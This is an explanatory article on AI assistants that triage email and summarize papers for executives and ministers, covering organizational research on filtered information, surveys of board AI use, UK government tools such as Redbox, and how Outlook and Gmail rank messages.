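# AI assistants that summarize and prioritize what executives and officials read

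## What is an AI reading assistant, and who filtered leaders' reading before it?

An AI reading assistant is software, built on a language model, that ranks, summarizes or drafts what someone reads. Vendors of email and meeting software sell these assistants to offices of every kind, and some governments have built their own. The stakes are highest when the readers are leaders, meaning executives, board directors, ministers and senior officials. Leaders routinely base decisions on papers they have had time to read only in part, so an assistant that chooses which part they read has some influence on what they decide.

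A hypothetical transport minister opens her laptop at half past seven. Her AI assistant has put nine of the 140 overnight emails at the top and moved most of the others into a folder for later. It has written half a page on yesterday's bridge inspection meeting, which she missed, covering what her colleagues decided and who has to do what. At ten she must approve or refuse a plan to reopen a bridge before winter, so the assistant has condensed 300 pages of engineering reports, legal advice and letters into a two-page brief. By eight she has read the nine emails, the meeting summary and the brief, but almost none of the other emails or the 300 pages.

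The inbox is an example of triage, which means sorting incoming messages by how soon, or whether, the leader should see them. The half page is a meeting summary, made by software that transcribes the speech and a model that shortens the transcript. The two pages are a briefing, a short text that condenses many documents for a decision. In each case the assistant selects from source material (the messages, speech or documents) and surfaces some of it, which means putting it where the leader will see it. The leader's access to the rest varies. An email ranked too low is still in a folder, where the minister may find it by Friday. The 300 pages also still exist, but she asked for a brief to avoid opening them. The transcript may be the only record of the meeting, if anyone kept it.

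### What the software does with the text

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict the next word. It produces a summary, like any other output, one word or piece of a word at a time, each a likely continuation of the text so far. The model contains nothing specific to this minister or this bridge, so those details have to come from the prompt, which is the text the software feeds to the model. The prompt includes her request, the documents, and usually a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the vendor or the organization that the reader seldom sees.

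The context window is the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Developers measure it in tokens, each roughly three-quarters of an English word. In April 2025, Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published *Redbox*, a record for an assistant of that name. It lists the windows of the models then available to civil servants: 128,000 tokens for GPT-4o, 200,000 for Claude 3 and a million for Gemini. At 400 words a page, the minister's 300 pages come to 120,000 words, or about 160,000 tokens, which would have fitted in the windows of Claude 3 and Gemini but not GPT-4o. When a bundle does not fit, the software has to cut it, split it or search it for passages.

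Some material can disappear even before a model processes the document. Redbox first converted every document to plain text, and DSIT warned that pictures and formatting such as headings, tables or footnotes might not survive. Engineers tend to put test results in tables and test conditions in footnotes, so both could be lost.

### Why leaders need filters

Leaders had filters for their reading long before they had software. Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, gave what is still the usual explanation of why they need them in *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* (1971). He observed that information uses up the attention of whoever receives it. Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) reprints his illustration, which begins with his neighbors buying their daughter a male and a female rabbit. A world rich in rabbits is poor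 in lettuce, and in the same way "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Simon added that the recipient bears most of the cost of information. He liked to suggest that friends calculate the price of their newspaper with their reading time included, and the result alarmed them, but they didn't cancel their subscriptions.

At 250 words a minute, the minister would need eight hours to read her 300 pages, but she can read the brief in a few minutes. Attaching the 300 pages took the sender no effort.

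Simon drew a design rule from this, which *Information and Attention* quotes. A computer or a new office relieves an organization only if it takes in more information than it puts out, so that it "listens and thinks more than it speaks". For Simon, the crucial question was how much information the system would allow to be "withheld from the attention of other parts of the system", whereas designers usually begin with the information it will supply. A good brief passes this test easily, but an assistant that writes up every meeting for people who would never have asked about it may fail, because it gives them more to read. The test measures only hours of attention, so an assistant could pass it while leaving out the one page the minister needed.

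### How doubts disappear on the way up

James March and Simon had already described one drawback of filtering in their book *Organizations* (1958). In what they called uncertainty absorption, someone draws a conclusion from a body of evidence and passes on only the conclusion.

Suppose an engineer tests a bearing for the minister's bridge and writes "probably safe below 5°C, two tests". Her head of section, who is compiling forty such results, shortens this to "safe below 5°C". The director's table for the ministry has a column with room for only one word, so the result becomes "safe". Nobody has lied, but the minister never sees the "probably", the temperature or the number of tests. She will not ask for a third test because she has no reason to suspect that there were only two.

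March and Simon thought that this step transferred power as well as information. In a passage quoted in *Information, Authority, and Smooth Communication in Organizations* (Deimen and Szalay, 2015), they wrote that no matter who holds formal authority, "the effective discretion is exercised at the points of uncertainty absorption". When the head of section deleted "probably", he made a small part of the minister's decision.

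Deimen and Szalay turned the idea into a mathematical model, with a fairly encouraging result. One division of a carmaker runs the market research and another chooses the design. Each wants the design to match the taste of its own customers. The researchers observe both tastes with some error, but report only the single design they infer from them. Headquarters controls only the size of each error. If it chooses well, so that the research measures the deciding division's market more precisely than the researchers' own, the recommendation becomes an unbiased estimate of the design the deciding division would have wanted. That division then adopts it unchanged, as if headquarters had handed the decision to the researchers.

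So a leader who never sees the evidence can still decide well if the two divisions have no standing conflict of interest and someone who cares about both has chosen what evidence to collect. Those conditions are hard to meet, and even when they are met, the people who wrote the summary make the deciding judgment.

An experiment suggests that doubts can disappear in retelling without anyone wanting them to, although March and Simon's account also includes the phrase "acquiring and exercising power", which might suggest a motive. In *The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information*, Graeber, Noy and Roth (2025) had participants listen to a one-minute economic forecast and pass it on in a voice message, and paid them for doing so faithfully. The researchers varied whether the original forecast was high or low and how reliable it sounded. Other participants heard either the originals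 or the retellings. Switching from a low forecast to a high one moved beliefs about the forecast by 1.37 standard deviations among those who heard originals and by 0.88 among those who heard retellings, a loss of 34%. For beliefs about reliability, the shift fell from 1.18 to 0.12, a loss that the researchers put at 91%.

The people passing on the message remembered how reliable it was when asked afterwards, and they rated its reliability as no less important than the forecast itself. It just did not come to mind while they were talking. When Graeber and colleagues put a conspicuous reminder on the recording screen to mention both, participants lost no more of the reliability information than of the forecast. These were people recruited online to retell something aloud, and a private secretary with the document on her desk may well do better. Still, the finding gives a reason to expect even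 honest and well-motivated people to drop caveats. Retelling also made solid claims sound weaker and shaky ones sound stronger, until listeners could barely tell them apart.

### Omission, fabrication and ordinary selection

A fabrication is a statement in a brief that nothing in the source material supports, such as a reference to a third test that never took place. A suspicious reader can look for the statement's basis in the documents, but an omission gives the reader no statement to check. Redbox attached a footer to every response reminding users that language models make mistakes and that they should check for errors. This is sensible advice against fabrications but hard to follow for omissions.

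An omission here means something that the brief leaves out even though it mattered to the leader's decision. Reducing the minister's 300 pages to two also removes material she does not need, such as distribution lists and the fourth letter making the same complaint. A workable test is whether she would have decided differently, or asked another question, if she had seen the missing material. The answer depends on the decision. A drainage survey matters little to whether the bridge should reopen in November but a great deal to next year's maintenance budget. The same two pages can therefore be a fair selection for one meeting but leave out something important for the next, so whoever writes them, person or program, has to know or guess which meeting they are for.

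The bearing is hard to classify because cutting a condition can make a statement false even when no words are added. Leaving out "below 5°C" is an omission, but it also creates a claim the engineer never made, that the bearing is "safe" even in a July heatwave, for which nobody tested it.

### The people who did the filtering

British ministers receive their papers in a red briefcase called the red box. Officials in the minister's private office fill it. The government named its Redbox assistant after the briefcase, according to the BBC's *AI chatbot for civil servants moves a step closer*. A former special adviser told the Institute for Government, a London think tank, of receiving 30 to 50 submissions a day. Each submission is a paper with evidence and a recommendation for the minister. According to the institute's *Strengthening private office* (2023), the private office co-ordinates and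 summarizes these papers, manages the diary and correspondence, and takes and distributes meeting notes. These tasks make up nearly everything vendors now offer to automate. Leaders did not always know how their staff filtered their reading. Private secretaries tend to write "box notes" on what the box contains, but the institute's *Ministers deserve better support from their private offices* mentions a junior minister who did not know this.

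Other leaders also have people who filter their reading. A chief of staff decides which papers and visitors reach a president or a chief executive. A company secretary assembles the papers that directors read before a board meeting. Intelligence officers select and edit the articles in the President's Daily Brief, a short classified digest for the US president, and a briefer often presents it in person.

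These people can answer questions, including questions about what they left out. A private secretary who set aside a letter on Tuesday can remember it on Thursday, when the minister asks whether anyone has objected. Questions can also distort what gets selected. Answers to readers of the Daily Brief typically went out as further articles in the same format, so one official's curiosity could make a subject seem important to all the others.

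Private secretaries also know things that no document contains. They advise on how to get things done in government, and an account quoted by the Institute for Government describes good ones who could go downstairs to calm people down or knew whom to call in another department. Such a secretary moves a dull letter to the top of the box because its author chairs a committee that votes tomorrow. An AI assistant can do the same only if the committee and the vote appear in its prompt or in data it can access. Many private secretaries lack this skill, though, and the Institute for Government found that new ones get little training and learn on the job.

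Leaders can also remove the people who filter their reading, within limits. The civil service appoints the private office, but ministers can request changes to the team, according to Civil Service World's *Decide how to run your private office and build strong relationships*, which calls the staff "gatekeepers of their time and attention". A proposal for ministerial chiefs of staff, described in WiredGov's *A chief of staff and experts needed to help ministers says Institute*, would have let ministers choose from a shortlist, on the grounds that the job depends on a close and trusting relationship. In listed British companies, the whole board normally decides whether to appoint or remove the company secretary, who assembles the directors' papers, so the chief executive cannot do so alone.

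Human filters were not neutral. According to the Institute for Government's *Ministerial private offices need boost*, the private office must be loyal to the minister while remaining part of the department. Those loyalties can conflict over papers that embarrass the department. The Institute for Government also warns new ministers that, without clear direction, their staff will fill the diary with meetings the staff think necessary. People can also influence a decision without hiding papers. Deimen and Szalay retell a case from the 1950s in which a manufacturing firm was buying an electronic data-processing system. The firm's controller asked for a rival bid, picked the rival himself from a list, and had his staff draw up criteria for comparing the offers. The staff recommended the rival. The controller said, "It was entirely their decision", and the study contains no sign of explicit manipulation.

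The best-documented failures are those where people died or a country went to war. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, articles in the President's Daily Brief on Iraqi weapons often did not convey how uncertain their judgments were, and some titles were more alarming than the text beneath them. Graeber and colleagues cite a RAND study of the longer 2002 intelligence estimate, whose executive summary dropped qualifiers that the full text contained. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which examined the loss of the space shuttle Columbia and its crew in 2003, found that it was hard for dissenting opinions to rise through NASA's hierarchy, even though an anonymous reporting system existed for them. The engineers assessing the damage from a piece of foam had little direct connection to the managers running the mission. *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* quotes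 the board's list of signals that were missing both then and before the Challenger disaster of 1986, which included information "overlooked or dropped from briefings".

For contrast, CAIB looked at the US Navy's nuclear reactor program, which had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Its leaders asked for minority opinions and bad news, and required more than one way for problems to reach decision-makers. When no one dissented, management had to carry out the critical examination itself.

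## Which executives and officials use these assistants?

Few leaders have said publicly whether software selects what they read. Most of the evidence comes from surveys, unnamed insiders and the teams that build the tools. A case counts here as confirmed if the leader or the organization has acknowledged it, as reported if the press learned of it from someone else, and as inferred if the only evidence is that the organization has the software.

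Leaders can also depend on an assistant indirectly, through their staff. Suppose the transport minister's private secretary pastes the 300 pages into a chatbot, tidies the result and sends it to her under his own name. The minister then reads what a language model selected, perhaps without knowing it. In Britain there is much better evidence for this indirect use than for use by ministers themselves.

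### Company directors

The highest figures come from OnBoard, a company that sells software for distributing board papers and running meetings. Its *Board Effectiveness Survey* (OnBoard, 2026) reports that 92% of the directors who responded had used AI for board work in the previous six months. Board work includes tasks such as formatting an agenda and cleaning up minutes. Among the directors who used AI, 54% used it to summarize reports, documents or board books (the bundles of papers that directors receive before a meeting), which implies that about half of all respondents did so. The figure for summarizing was higher among directors of commercial companies, at 62%. Nonprofit directors most often used AI for minutes. OnBoard's explanation is that on small nonprofit boards the director and the administrator may be the same person.

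The survey's 531 respondents included chief executives, company secretaries and board administrators as well as directors. For board work, 58% used ChatGPT, 53% Microsoft Copilot, 28% Gemini and 24% Claude. Only 5% named AI built into board-management software. These are shares of all respondents, according to a caption on OnBoard's website, but the report presents the 8% who used the Chinese model DeepSeek as a share of directors. OnBoard makes a similar mistake when it says that AI use among directors rose from 69% in 2025 to 92%. Its own table shows that 31% of the 2025 respondents used no AI, so the 69% seems to describe all respondents that year. The comparable figure for 2026 is 89%, which is still a steep rise in nine months.

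OnBoard does not say how it found its respondents or how many of them were directors. It may have recruited some of them through its website. Twelve days before the survey closed, OnBoard's *Cybersecurity Essentials for Boards of Directors* invited readers to spend ten minutes describing how their board was performing, in return for data on how it compared with others. The same invitation appeared on *From Risk to Readiness*, the page for the previous year's results. A director who visits a software vendor's website and wants to compare boards is probably keener on technology than most. But the invitation did not name the survey, and OnBoard may have recruited people in other ways too, so nobody outside the company can tell how large this bias is.

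OnBoard also has a commercial interest in the result. It ends the report by advertising its own AI as the safe alternative to the tools directors already use, and it promoted the 92% figure in a paid article in Fortune, *Most boards have no AI policy*. The company goes well beyond the data when it tells directors in the report that there is a better than 90% chance that several members of their board have put the board book through a consumer AI tool in the last ninety days. It published no figures for that period, and none that separate consumer accounts from those a company pays for.

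Deloitte's *Board use of AI* (2026), a second survey from the same spring, looks very different. Deloitte and the Society for Corporate Governance surveyed the society's members, mainly corporate secretaries and in-house lawyers, who represented 92 public and 14 private companies. They asked whether, to the members' knowledge, their board or its committees had used AI in connection with meetings in the past six months. Of the 73 public-company respondents who answered, 71% did not know. The share was 62% at companies worth more than $10 billion and 85% at those worth between $2 billion and $10 billion. *Society Members Speak! Board Use of AI* (Morrison, 2026), a summary by a co-author of the survey, lists the uses that the other respondents mostly knew of: analyzing reports, summarizing papers before a meeting, and preparing questions and topics for discussion.

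The two surveys differed in their questions, respondents and boards. OnBoard's directors reported on their own use, whereas Deloitte's respondents reported on the directors they serve, and a corporate secretary cannot see what a director does on a private account. Among Deloitte's public companies, 47% did not expressly support AI in board work, which gives their directors a reason not to mention using it. About nine in ten of those companies were worth more than $2 billion, while OnBoard's sample included nonprofits.

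Deloitte's result does not support OnBoard's, because a secretary might answer "don't know" whether the directors were using AI privately or reading every page themselves. Deloitte's published results also do not show an answer for "not used", so a secretary who was sure that the directors used no AI had no obvious option to choose. The surveys confirm that some directors have a model summarize their papers, and on OnBoard's figures it could be a large share, but neither gives a reliable rate for boards in general. Deloitte's result is more useful as evidence that company secretaries, who assemble the board papers, often do not know how the directors read them.

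Some of Deloitte's respondents commented that the AI users they knew of were sometimes management or governance staff preparing board materials, rather than directors reading them. If a director then uploads those materials to ChatGPT, she gets a summary of a summary, and either one could omit a caveat. Neither survey reported how many directors read the full papers as well as the summary, which would matter more for judging the effect of omissions than the number who use AI.

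### Mark Zuckerberg's "CEO agent"

The most prominent case of a named executive is Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta. In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that he was building a "CEO agent" to help him do his job. An agent is software that uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps, such as searching files and messages for an answer. According to the Journal's story, which Mint reprinted as *Mark Zuckerberg is building an AI agent*, the tool was still in development but was already retrieving answers that he would normally have to go through layers of people to get. The Journal attributed all of this to one unnamed person familiar with the project.

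Later coverage added little. Meta did not immediately answer a request for comment from Fortune (2026). *The message Mark Zuckerberg is sending with his AI sidekick* (Heimer, 2026) repeated the Journal's account and noted that details were scarce. In September, two Northwestern University professors wrote in an opinion piece, *Mark Zuckerberg is outsourcing his thinking to AI* (Ottino and Uzzi, 2026), that he had been using the agent. Their piece drew on a Reuters investigation. The case therefore still rests on press reports. Zuckerberg also has a commercial reason to be seen with such a tool, since he wants everyone inside and outside Meta to have a personal agent eventually.

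If the description is right, the agent changes who filters what he hears. An agent that searched the bridge engineer's notes might show the minister her "probably" directly. Ottino and Uzzi worry more about what is lost along with the layers, since someone in one of them might have challenged the premise of the question or remembered that the company tried the same thing three years ago. Which effect is stronger at Meta depends on what the agent can search and how it chooses among the results, and the press accounts describe neither.

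Meta's employees have similar tools. The Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that one employee built Second Brain, which searches project documents and answers questions about them, and described it to colleagues as "meant to be like an AI chief of staff". It also reported that AI use now counts in employees' performance reviews, which gives them a reason to be seen using these tools even if the tools don't help. This reporting doesn't show which of Meta's senior managers read the output.

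### British ministers' offices

Britain has a fairly full public record of who uses these assistants, mainly because its government built its own and ministers had to answer questions about them in Parliament. In January 2024 Alex Burghart, then a Cabinet Office minister, listed three private offices with access to the government's Redbox assistant, then called Redbox Copilot (Burghart, 2024, *Ministers' Private Offices*). They were his own, that of the Cabinet Secretary (the country's most senior civil servant) and that of the civil service's chief operating officer. Formal testing in these offices had begun or was about to begin.

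This confirms that the software reached the people who fill a minister's red box, but not that Burghart read anything Redbox wrote. When the Cabinet Office widened the trial, the BBC reported that the department ultimately wanted every civil servant to have access. Developers expected staff to ask Redbox questions about letters, briefings, minutes and speech transcripts, and were considering adding parliamentary proceedings. Officials had few other options because the Cabinet Office banned ChatGPT. DSIT described Redbox as a sanctioned way to use similar models on documents classified up to "official sensitive".

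The government's Incubator for AI (i.AI) eventually gave Redbox to more than 6,000 people. According to its project page, *Building better government*, they held 150,000 chats containing 1.3 million messages, or about 25 chats per user over the life of the tool. i.AI retired Redbox in 2025 because Microsoft Copilot and Gemini had become widely available in government. That also made the use of AI in ministers' offices harder to track. In 2024 a minister could list three private offices that had one experimental tool, but when a whole department has Copilot, a list of who has access is little help in working out who uses it on the minister's papers.

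One department, the Department for Business and Trade (now the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, according to Apolitical), kept a tool derived from Redbox. It had borrowed the code in 2024 and changed it so much that it renamed the result DBT Assist. In *From Redbox to DBT Assist*, Dennen and Chernbumroong (2026) describe a tool within it that checks submissions before they go to ministers. A policy adviser told them that it "challenges the clarity of argument and evidence bases" and saves time by preventing papers from coming back for correction.

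In the same post, Dennen and Chernbumroong say the interface has to make accountability clear because officials who use an AI-generated summary in a ministerial submission have their own names on the paper. The team building the tool evidently expects such summaries to end up in papers for ministers, but Dennen and Chernbumroong do not say how many do. They list clear labelling of AI-generated content among the things that create trust, but do not say whether the label stays on the text when an official copies it into a submission.

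Redbox was also part of Humphrey, a package of tools that the government launched in January 2025. The government named it after Sir Humphrey Appleby, the senior civil servant in the sitcom *Yes Minister*, who often controls what his minister finds out. Two other tools in the package also affect what leaders read.

Minute transcribes and summarizes meetings. Global Government Forum's *Yes, civil servant* (2025) reported that it could handle meetings classified up to Official-Sensitive and write summaries in the Cabinet Office's style for minutes. Most civil service meetings have no minute-taker, so the software would produce records of many meetings that would otherwise have none. Several public sector organizations were testing it at the time. The incubator's later project page still describes Redbox but has no entry for Minute, so it doesn't show how many officials now use Minute or how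 many ministers read its summaries.

Parlex searches and analyzes what members of parliament have said in debates, written questions and committee hearings. The official record grows by 500 pages a day, and the incubator presents Parlex partly as a way to prepare ministers better. Parlex reached the Cabinet Office and No 10, the prime minister's office, in November 2025, so staff close to the prime minister have an assistant that selects material. It has more than 700 active users, though the incubator does not say how many work in either place. Because the material is public, a minister who was unprepared for a hostile question because Parlex missed a speech could at least find that speech later.

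Other British tools serve officials further from the minister. Scout helps experts review major projects, such as railways, by summarizing hundreds of documents about a project and pointing out potential risks. The incubator is still testing Scout. The Home Office has tried a tool that summarizes asylum interviews for caseworkers. The people who use these tools also make or inform decisions, but evidence about them is of little use for understanding a minister's reading.

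### Other governments

Japan has made an assistant available on a much larger scale. About 180,000 officials have access to Gennai, the government's own system, which gained agent functions in October 2026. Some of them presumably write papers for ministers, and a few may be senior enough to count as leaders themselves. But the figure only counts people with access, so any effect on what Japanese leaders read has to be inferred.

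The CIA is closer to the top of government because its analysts supply much of the material in the President's Daily Brief. The agency has produced its first AI-generated intelligence report, which is a bigger step than using a model to search files, and it plans to introduce AI "coworkers". These facts do not show whether a president has been given an AI-generated report.

A few heads of government have used chatbots directly. While prime minister of Sweden, Ulf Kristersson confirmed to the newspaper *Dagens industri* in August 2025 that he quite often consulted ChatGPT and the French service Le Chat for a second opinion. The press has also reported that President Trump has used chatbots. A chatbot that gives a leader a second opinion has some influence over him, but it controls less of what he reads than an assistant that sorts his inbox does, because he still gets the papers his staff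 chose and knows that he has asked for something extra.

### What governments have declined to disclose

Freedom of information law has produced one detailed record of a minister's own use. In March 2025, New Scientist published the ChatGPT records of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary. He had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. These questions show him using ChatGPT as a search tool, but don't show him giving it his papers to summarize.

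The disclosure encouraged others to make similar requests. A later column in New Scientist says researchers in Canada, Australia and elsewhere asked its author how to word them. One request in April 2025 established that Feryal Clark, then Britain's minister for AI, had not used ChatGPT in her official role, although she had praised its benefits. Many others failed as governments relied more heavily on legal exemptions. Also in April 2025, someone asked for records of any interactions between UK ministers and AI chatbots. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology refused on 10 May, according to its *Records of interactions with ChatGPT* (2025), so the request did not reveal whether ministers had used the tools.

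Even a full release of a minister's chat logs would miss most of the relevant use. Kyle's records existed because he typed the questions himself. If a private secretary had used Redbox to shorten a submission, a search of the minister's account would not have revealed it, and the submission would have revealed it only if someone had labelled the summary. Otherwise, a researcher would have to ask the private office how it prepared the paper.

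For *Is Keir Starmer being advised by AI?* (2025), New Scientist tried to find out whether officials were using AI to prepare advice for the British prime minister, but government departments would not say. Staff in the prime minister's office got the Parlex software about five months later. Their access to it makes AI-assisted advice to the prime minister more likely but does not confirm it.

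## How does an assistant decide which messages come first?

In April 2025, Microsoft began releasing "Prioritize my inbox", a triage assistant in its email program, Outlook, and it has described in some detail what the feature does. It is for people who have a paid Copilot licence and choose to turn it on, according to the copy of the launch notice in Cloudscout's *MC1020481*. In an article about its own staff's experience, Microsoft said it had made the feature available to 3.7 million email accounts. Nobody has published how many of those accounts belong to leaders, or how well the feature works for them, so this section relies on vendors' documentation, reviewers' trials and research on the email of people who aren't leaders.

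### One email's route through Outlook

Suppose the chief executive of the company repairing the transport minister's bridge turns the feature on. Outlook asks her for at least one instruction about what makes an email high priority. She types "It's about a customer complaint", an example from Microsoft's help page, *Prioritize my inbox*. The next morning, a haulage firm emails her to say that the repairs have blocked its yard for a week and that it wants an answer by Friday.

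Outlook delivers the email without waiting for Copilot, which assesses it in parallel. Copilot considers the people on the thread, their job titles, the content of the email and other factors that Microsoft doesn't list. It also applies the chief executive's instruction and a starting set of rules, which Microsoft writes. It then marks the email as high, normal or low priority. Microsoft says that Copilot tends to give higher priority to emails that require the reader to act. The haulier's request for an answer should therefore raise the email's priority, as should the instruction about complaints.

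If Copilot rates an email as high priority, an up arrow appears beside it in the message list. Outlook shows a down arrow for low priority only if the user changes a setting, so by default low-priority and normal emails look alike. The list also shows Copilot's short summary in place of the email's first line. The summary is more useful than a first line that is only a greeting, but it also replaces any warning the sender put there for busy people who read no further.

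When the chief executive opens the email, she sees a few lines explaining why Copilot rated it as important. If the reason is bad, she can write a better instruction. But Microsoft describes these explanations only for messages rated important, and an explanation would be more useful to her on an email that Copilot had wrongly left unmarked.

She can also sort her inbox by priority or filter it to show only high-priority mail. Sorting would leave a normal-priority email further down the list, but the filter would hide it.

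Copilot sets an email's priority when it arrives and does not change it later, so new instructions apply only to future mail. If it rated the haulier's email as normal on Monday, the email will still be rated normal on Thursday evening, when she has one day left to answer.

### What Outlook never ranks

Microsoft lists several kinds of mail that Copilot does not evaluate:

- mail that arrives in any folder except the inbox, for example because a rule sends it to a subfolder
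- mail that its sender marked as low importance
- meeting mail, such as invitations, declines and proposals for a new time
- encrypted messages whose content Copilot cannot see
- mail with very little content
- out-of-office replies and notices that a message could not be delivered
- messages in quarantine
- mail that people send only to themselves

Most of these exclusions are usually sensible, since few executives want an assistant to rank out-of-office replies. But an urgent message like "Stop the concrete pour, call me" could also be excluded for having very little content, and Microsoft doesn't say how short a message has to be for that to happen.

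Users are most likely to exclude messages from Copilot's ranking by setting up rules that move them out of the inbox. Someone who set up a rule three years ago to keep a project's frequent emails out of the inbox may have forgotten it. In early 2026 Microsoft also began letting users describe a rule in plain language and have Copilot write it, according to the copy of its notice on PUPUWEB. An executive could therefore ask Copilot to file a regulator's emails in a separate folder, which would also exclude them from the ranking.

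### Five messages before breakfast

Imagine that the haulier's complaint is one of five messages the chief executive receives that morning.

| Message | What follows from Microsoft's documentation | What nobody outside can tell |
|---|---|---|
| An encrypted warning from a site engineer about a cracked bearing | Copilot gives it no priority if it cannot see the content | How Copilot would have ranked the same words unencrypted |
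| An ordinary email from the board's chair: "Lunch on Thursday? Let me know today" | Copilot assesses it, and the request for an answer should help | Whether a senior job title raises the priority, and by how much |
| A letter from the safety regulator, which an old rule moves to a subfolder | Copilot gives it no priority | Whether the chief executive ever opens the subfolder |
| A decline of Thursday's meeting: "Can't come, the load test failed" | Copilot gives it no priority because it is meeting mail | Whether she reads the reason or only sees that one person has dropped out |
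| The haulier's complaint | Copilot assesses it, and it matches her instruction | Whether the match guarantees a high priority |

Copilot never ranks some of the messages, including all three about safety, and the message about lunch is one of two that it might put first. The example is contrived to produce this result, and on most mornings the mail that Copilot skips will be routine.

Two of the three skipped messages, the encrypted warning and the decline, are still in the inbox without an arrow, so they look like any email that Copilot assessed as unremarkable. A leader would find them by scrolling through the whole list but not by filtering for high priority. The regulator's letter is not in the inbox because the old rule moved it, and would have done so without Copilot.

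The right-hand column is long because Microsoft does not publish the starting rules. Tony Redmond, who has written about Microsoft's email software since the 1990s, guesses in Practical 365's *Prioritize My Inbox Advances the State of the Email Filtering Art* (2025) that they favor messages from the user's managers and regular correspondents, personal rather than automatic messages, and emails with attachments or shared files. He calls the processing a "black box" that users can influence only through their own instructions. If he is right about regular correspondents, the assistant has another reason to rank the chair's message about lunch above the haulier's, because the haulier has never written before.

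### Gmail's AI Inbox and Gemini's Daily Brief

Gmail's AI Inbox, which Google announced in January 2026, is a separate page with sections for suggested to-dos and topics to catch up on. Most emails do not appear on it individually, whereas Outlook marks emails in a list that still contains everything in the inbox. To choose what goes on the page, Google's software identifies the user's "VIPs". According to Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era*, the software uses how often the user emails someone, whether that person is in the user's contacts, and relationships it can infer from the content of messages.

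According to Google's *Manage to-dos and topics with AI Inbox*, AI Inbox draws only on the Primary tab, which leaves out mail that Gmail has sorted under headings such as Promotions, and it skips anything the user has archived, muted or snoozed. It does not support encrypted emails, attachments or delegated inboxes, which their owners let somebody else read. Many secretaries handle a leader's mail through a delegated inbox. A regulator's letter often arrives as a PDF under a covering line such as "please see attached", and AI Inbox would read only that line. Meeting declines are not on Google's list of exclusions, so news of the failed load test might be more likely to surface in Gmail than in Outlook.

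If the user clicks "Mark all as read" on AI Inbox's page of topics, Gmail also marks the underlying emails as read, so someone who later scans the inbox for unread mail would pass over emails she has seen only in summary. According to Android Authority's *Gmail will soon help you make sense of your messy inbox, Inbox-style* (2026), Google says the software uses signals such as reading, archiving or deleting an email to tell whether the user has already looked at a task. But a leader may read a complaint without dealing with it.

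Every morning, Daily Brief in Google's Gemini app makes a list from the user's Gmail, Google Calendar and earlier chats with Gemini. By September 2026 the list had three sections, according to 9to5Google: "Top of mind" for things to do soon, "FYI" for other items with dates attached, and "Looking ahead" for longer-term goals. Users can look up the source of each item and mark items as helpful or not. According to Google's help page, Daily Brief works only with personal accounts, so it would not cover a minister's departmental mail unless she used a private account for government business.

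Reviewers' trials of the two products gave mixed results, though two people's inboxes are limited evidence. AI Inbox showed one Android Authority reviewer a parking warning from his apartment complex that he thought he might have missed, the kind of small item that gets lost under newer mail. Another Android Authority reviewer, who tried Daily Brief, complained of constant reminders about emails he was ignoring on purpose. The brief also kept suggesting more ways for him to use Gemini.

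### Why an unlikely message can deserve to come first

Any ranking of this kind has to weigh how likely a message is to matter against how much would be lost if the leader missed it. Let p be the chance that the message matters, L the loss if she misses it, and c the cost of reading it, with L and c in the same unit, such as minutes of her time. Leaving the message out costs p × L on average. The assistant should therefore surface it if

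p × L > c.

Suppose an engineer sends an email about an odd noise from a bearing. Such noises are nearly always harmless, so the chance that this one signals a real problem is only 2%, but ignoring a real problem would lead to 1,000 minutes of meetings, inspections and apologies. Ignoring the email would therefore take up an average of 20 minutes (0.02 × 1,000), while reading it takes three, so the chief executive should see it. A filter that shows only messages with more than a 50% chance of mattering would leave it out.

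The break-even probability is the time it takes to read a message (c) divided by the time lost by missing one that matters (L), which here is 0.003. A cut-off of 0.5 is right only when the time lost is twice the reading time, or six minutes in this case. That may be about right for the lunch invitation. Reading a hundred emails like the engineer's would take 300 minutes, while missing them all would lead to an average loss of 2,000 minutes.

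In the late 1990s, Microsoft researchers studied when a computer should interrupt someone to announce an email. One method, described in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 2013), sorts emails into classes of criticality, each with a rate at which losses build up while the email waits. An email's expected criticality is the average of these rates, weighted by the probability that it belongs to each class. The computer should interrupt if the expected criticality, multiplied by the delay the interruption would prevent, exceeds the loss the interruption would cause.

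Suppose there is a 2% chance that the chief executive loses 500 minutes for every hour an email waits, and otherwise she loses nothing. The email's expected criticality is 10 minutes an hour. If she is in a meeting for four hours, she would lose 40 minutes on average by waiting, so an interruption that takes three minutes of her time is worth it. If she will look at her inbox in ten minutes anyway, she would lose less than two minutes on average, so the computer should not interrupt her. By this reasoning, the case for showing her an email can change while it sits in the inbox, and a priority fixed on arrival cannot reflect that change.

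The simple rule wrongly treats c as fixed at three minutes. If eighty emails pass the test, reading the last of them takes time she needs for the bridge. Horvitz and colleagues made a similar allowance by letting the cost of an alert grow with the number of messages in it. An assistant for a busy leader must go further and rank emails by expected loss per minute of reading, highest first, stopping when she runs out of time. It also needs a figure for L, which depends on what she is deciding that week. A good private secretary has a rough idea of that figure. Neither Microsoft nor Google has disclosed whether its assistant estimates L or what cut-off it uses.

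The rule also suggests that an assistant could flag the encrypted warning by reporting that an unreadable message from the site engineer had arrived. Copilot cannot judge p from text it cannot read, but a very small p is enough when L is large, and an engineer who encrypts an email probably thinks it is sensitive.

A test on a real inbox shows how much the cut-off for ignoring an email matters. In *Measure Before You Train*, Lucca (2026) compared several systems on 231 of his own emails, using an inbox assistant that he runs himself. He labeled 68 of the emails as needing a reply or a task. A simple statistical classifier trained on his labels correctly judged whether an email was noise 90% of the time, compared with 81% for Gemma 4 26B, a Google language model. The classifier was more accurate because it was better at recognizing noise, but it ignored 12 of the 68 emails that needed action,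 while Gemma ignored only three.

Lucca then set the penalty for a missed email at ten times that for a useless task, and chose the classifier's cut-off to keep the total penalty low. The classifier now missed seven of the 68 instead of 12, but left 33 noise emails in the inbox instead of four. This is the trade-off in p × L > c, with 29 more noise emails let through to catch five more of the 68. With so few emails, the differences in total penalty among the leading systems were not statistically significant, so the study is better evidence for the trade-off than for any one system.

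### Junior staff and strangers

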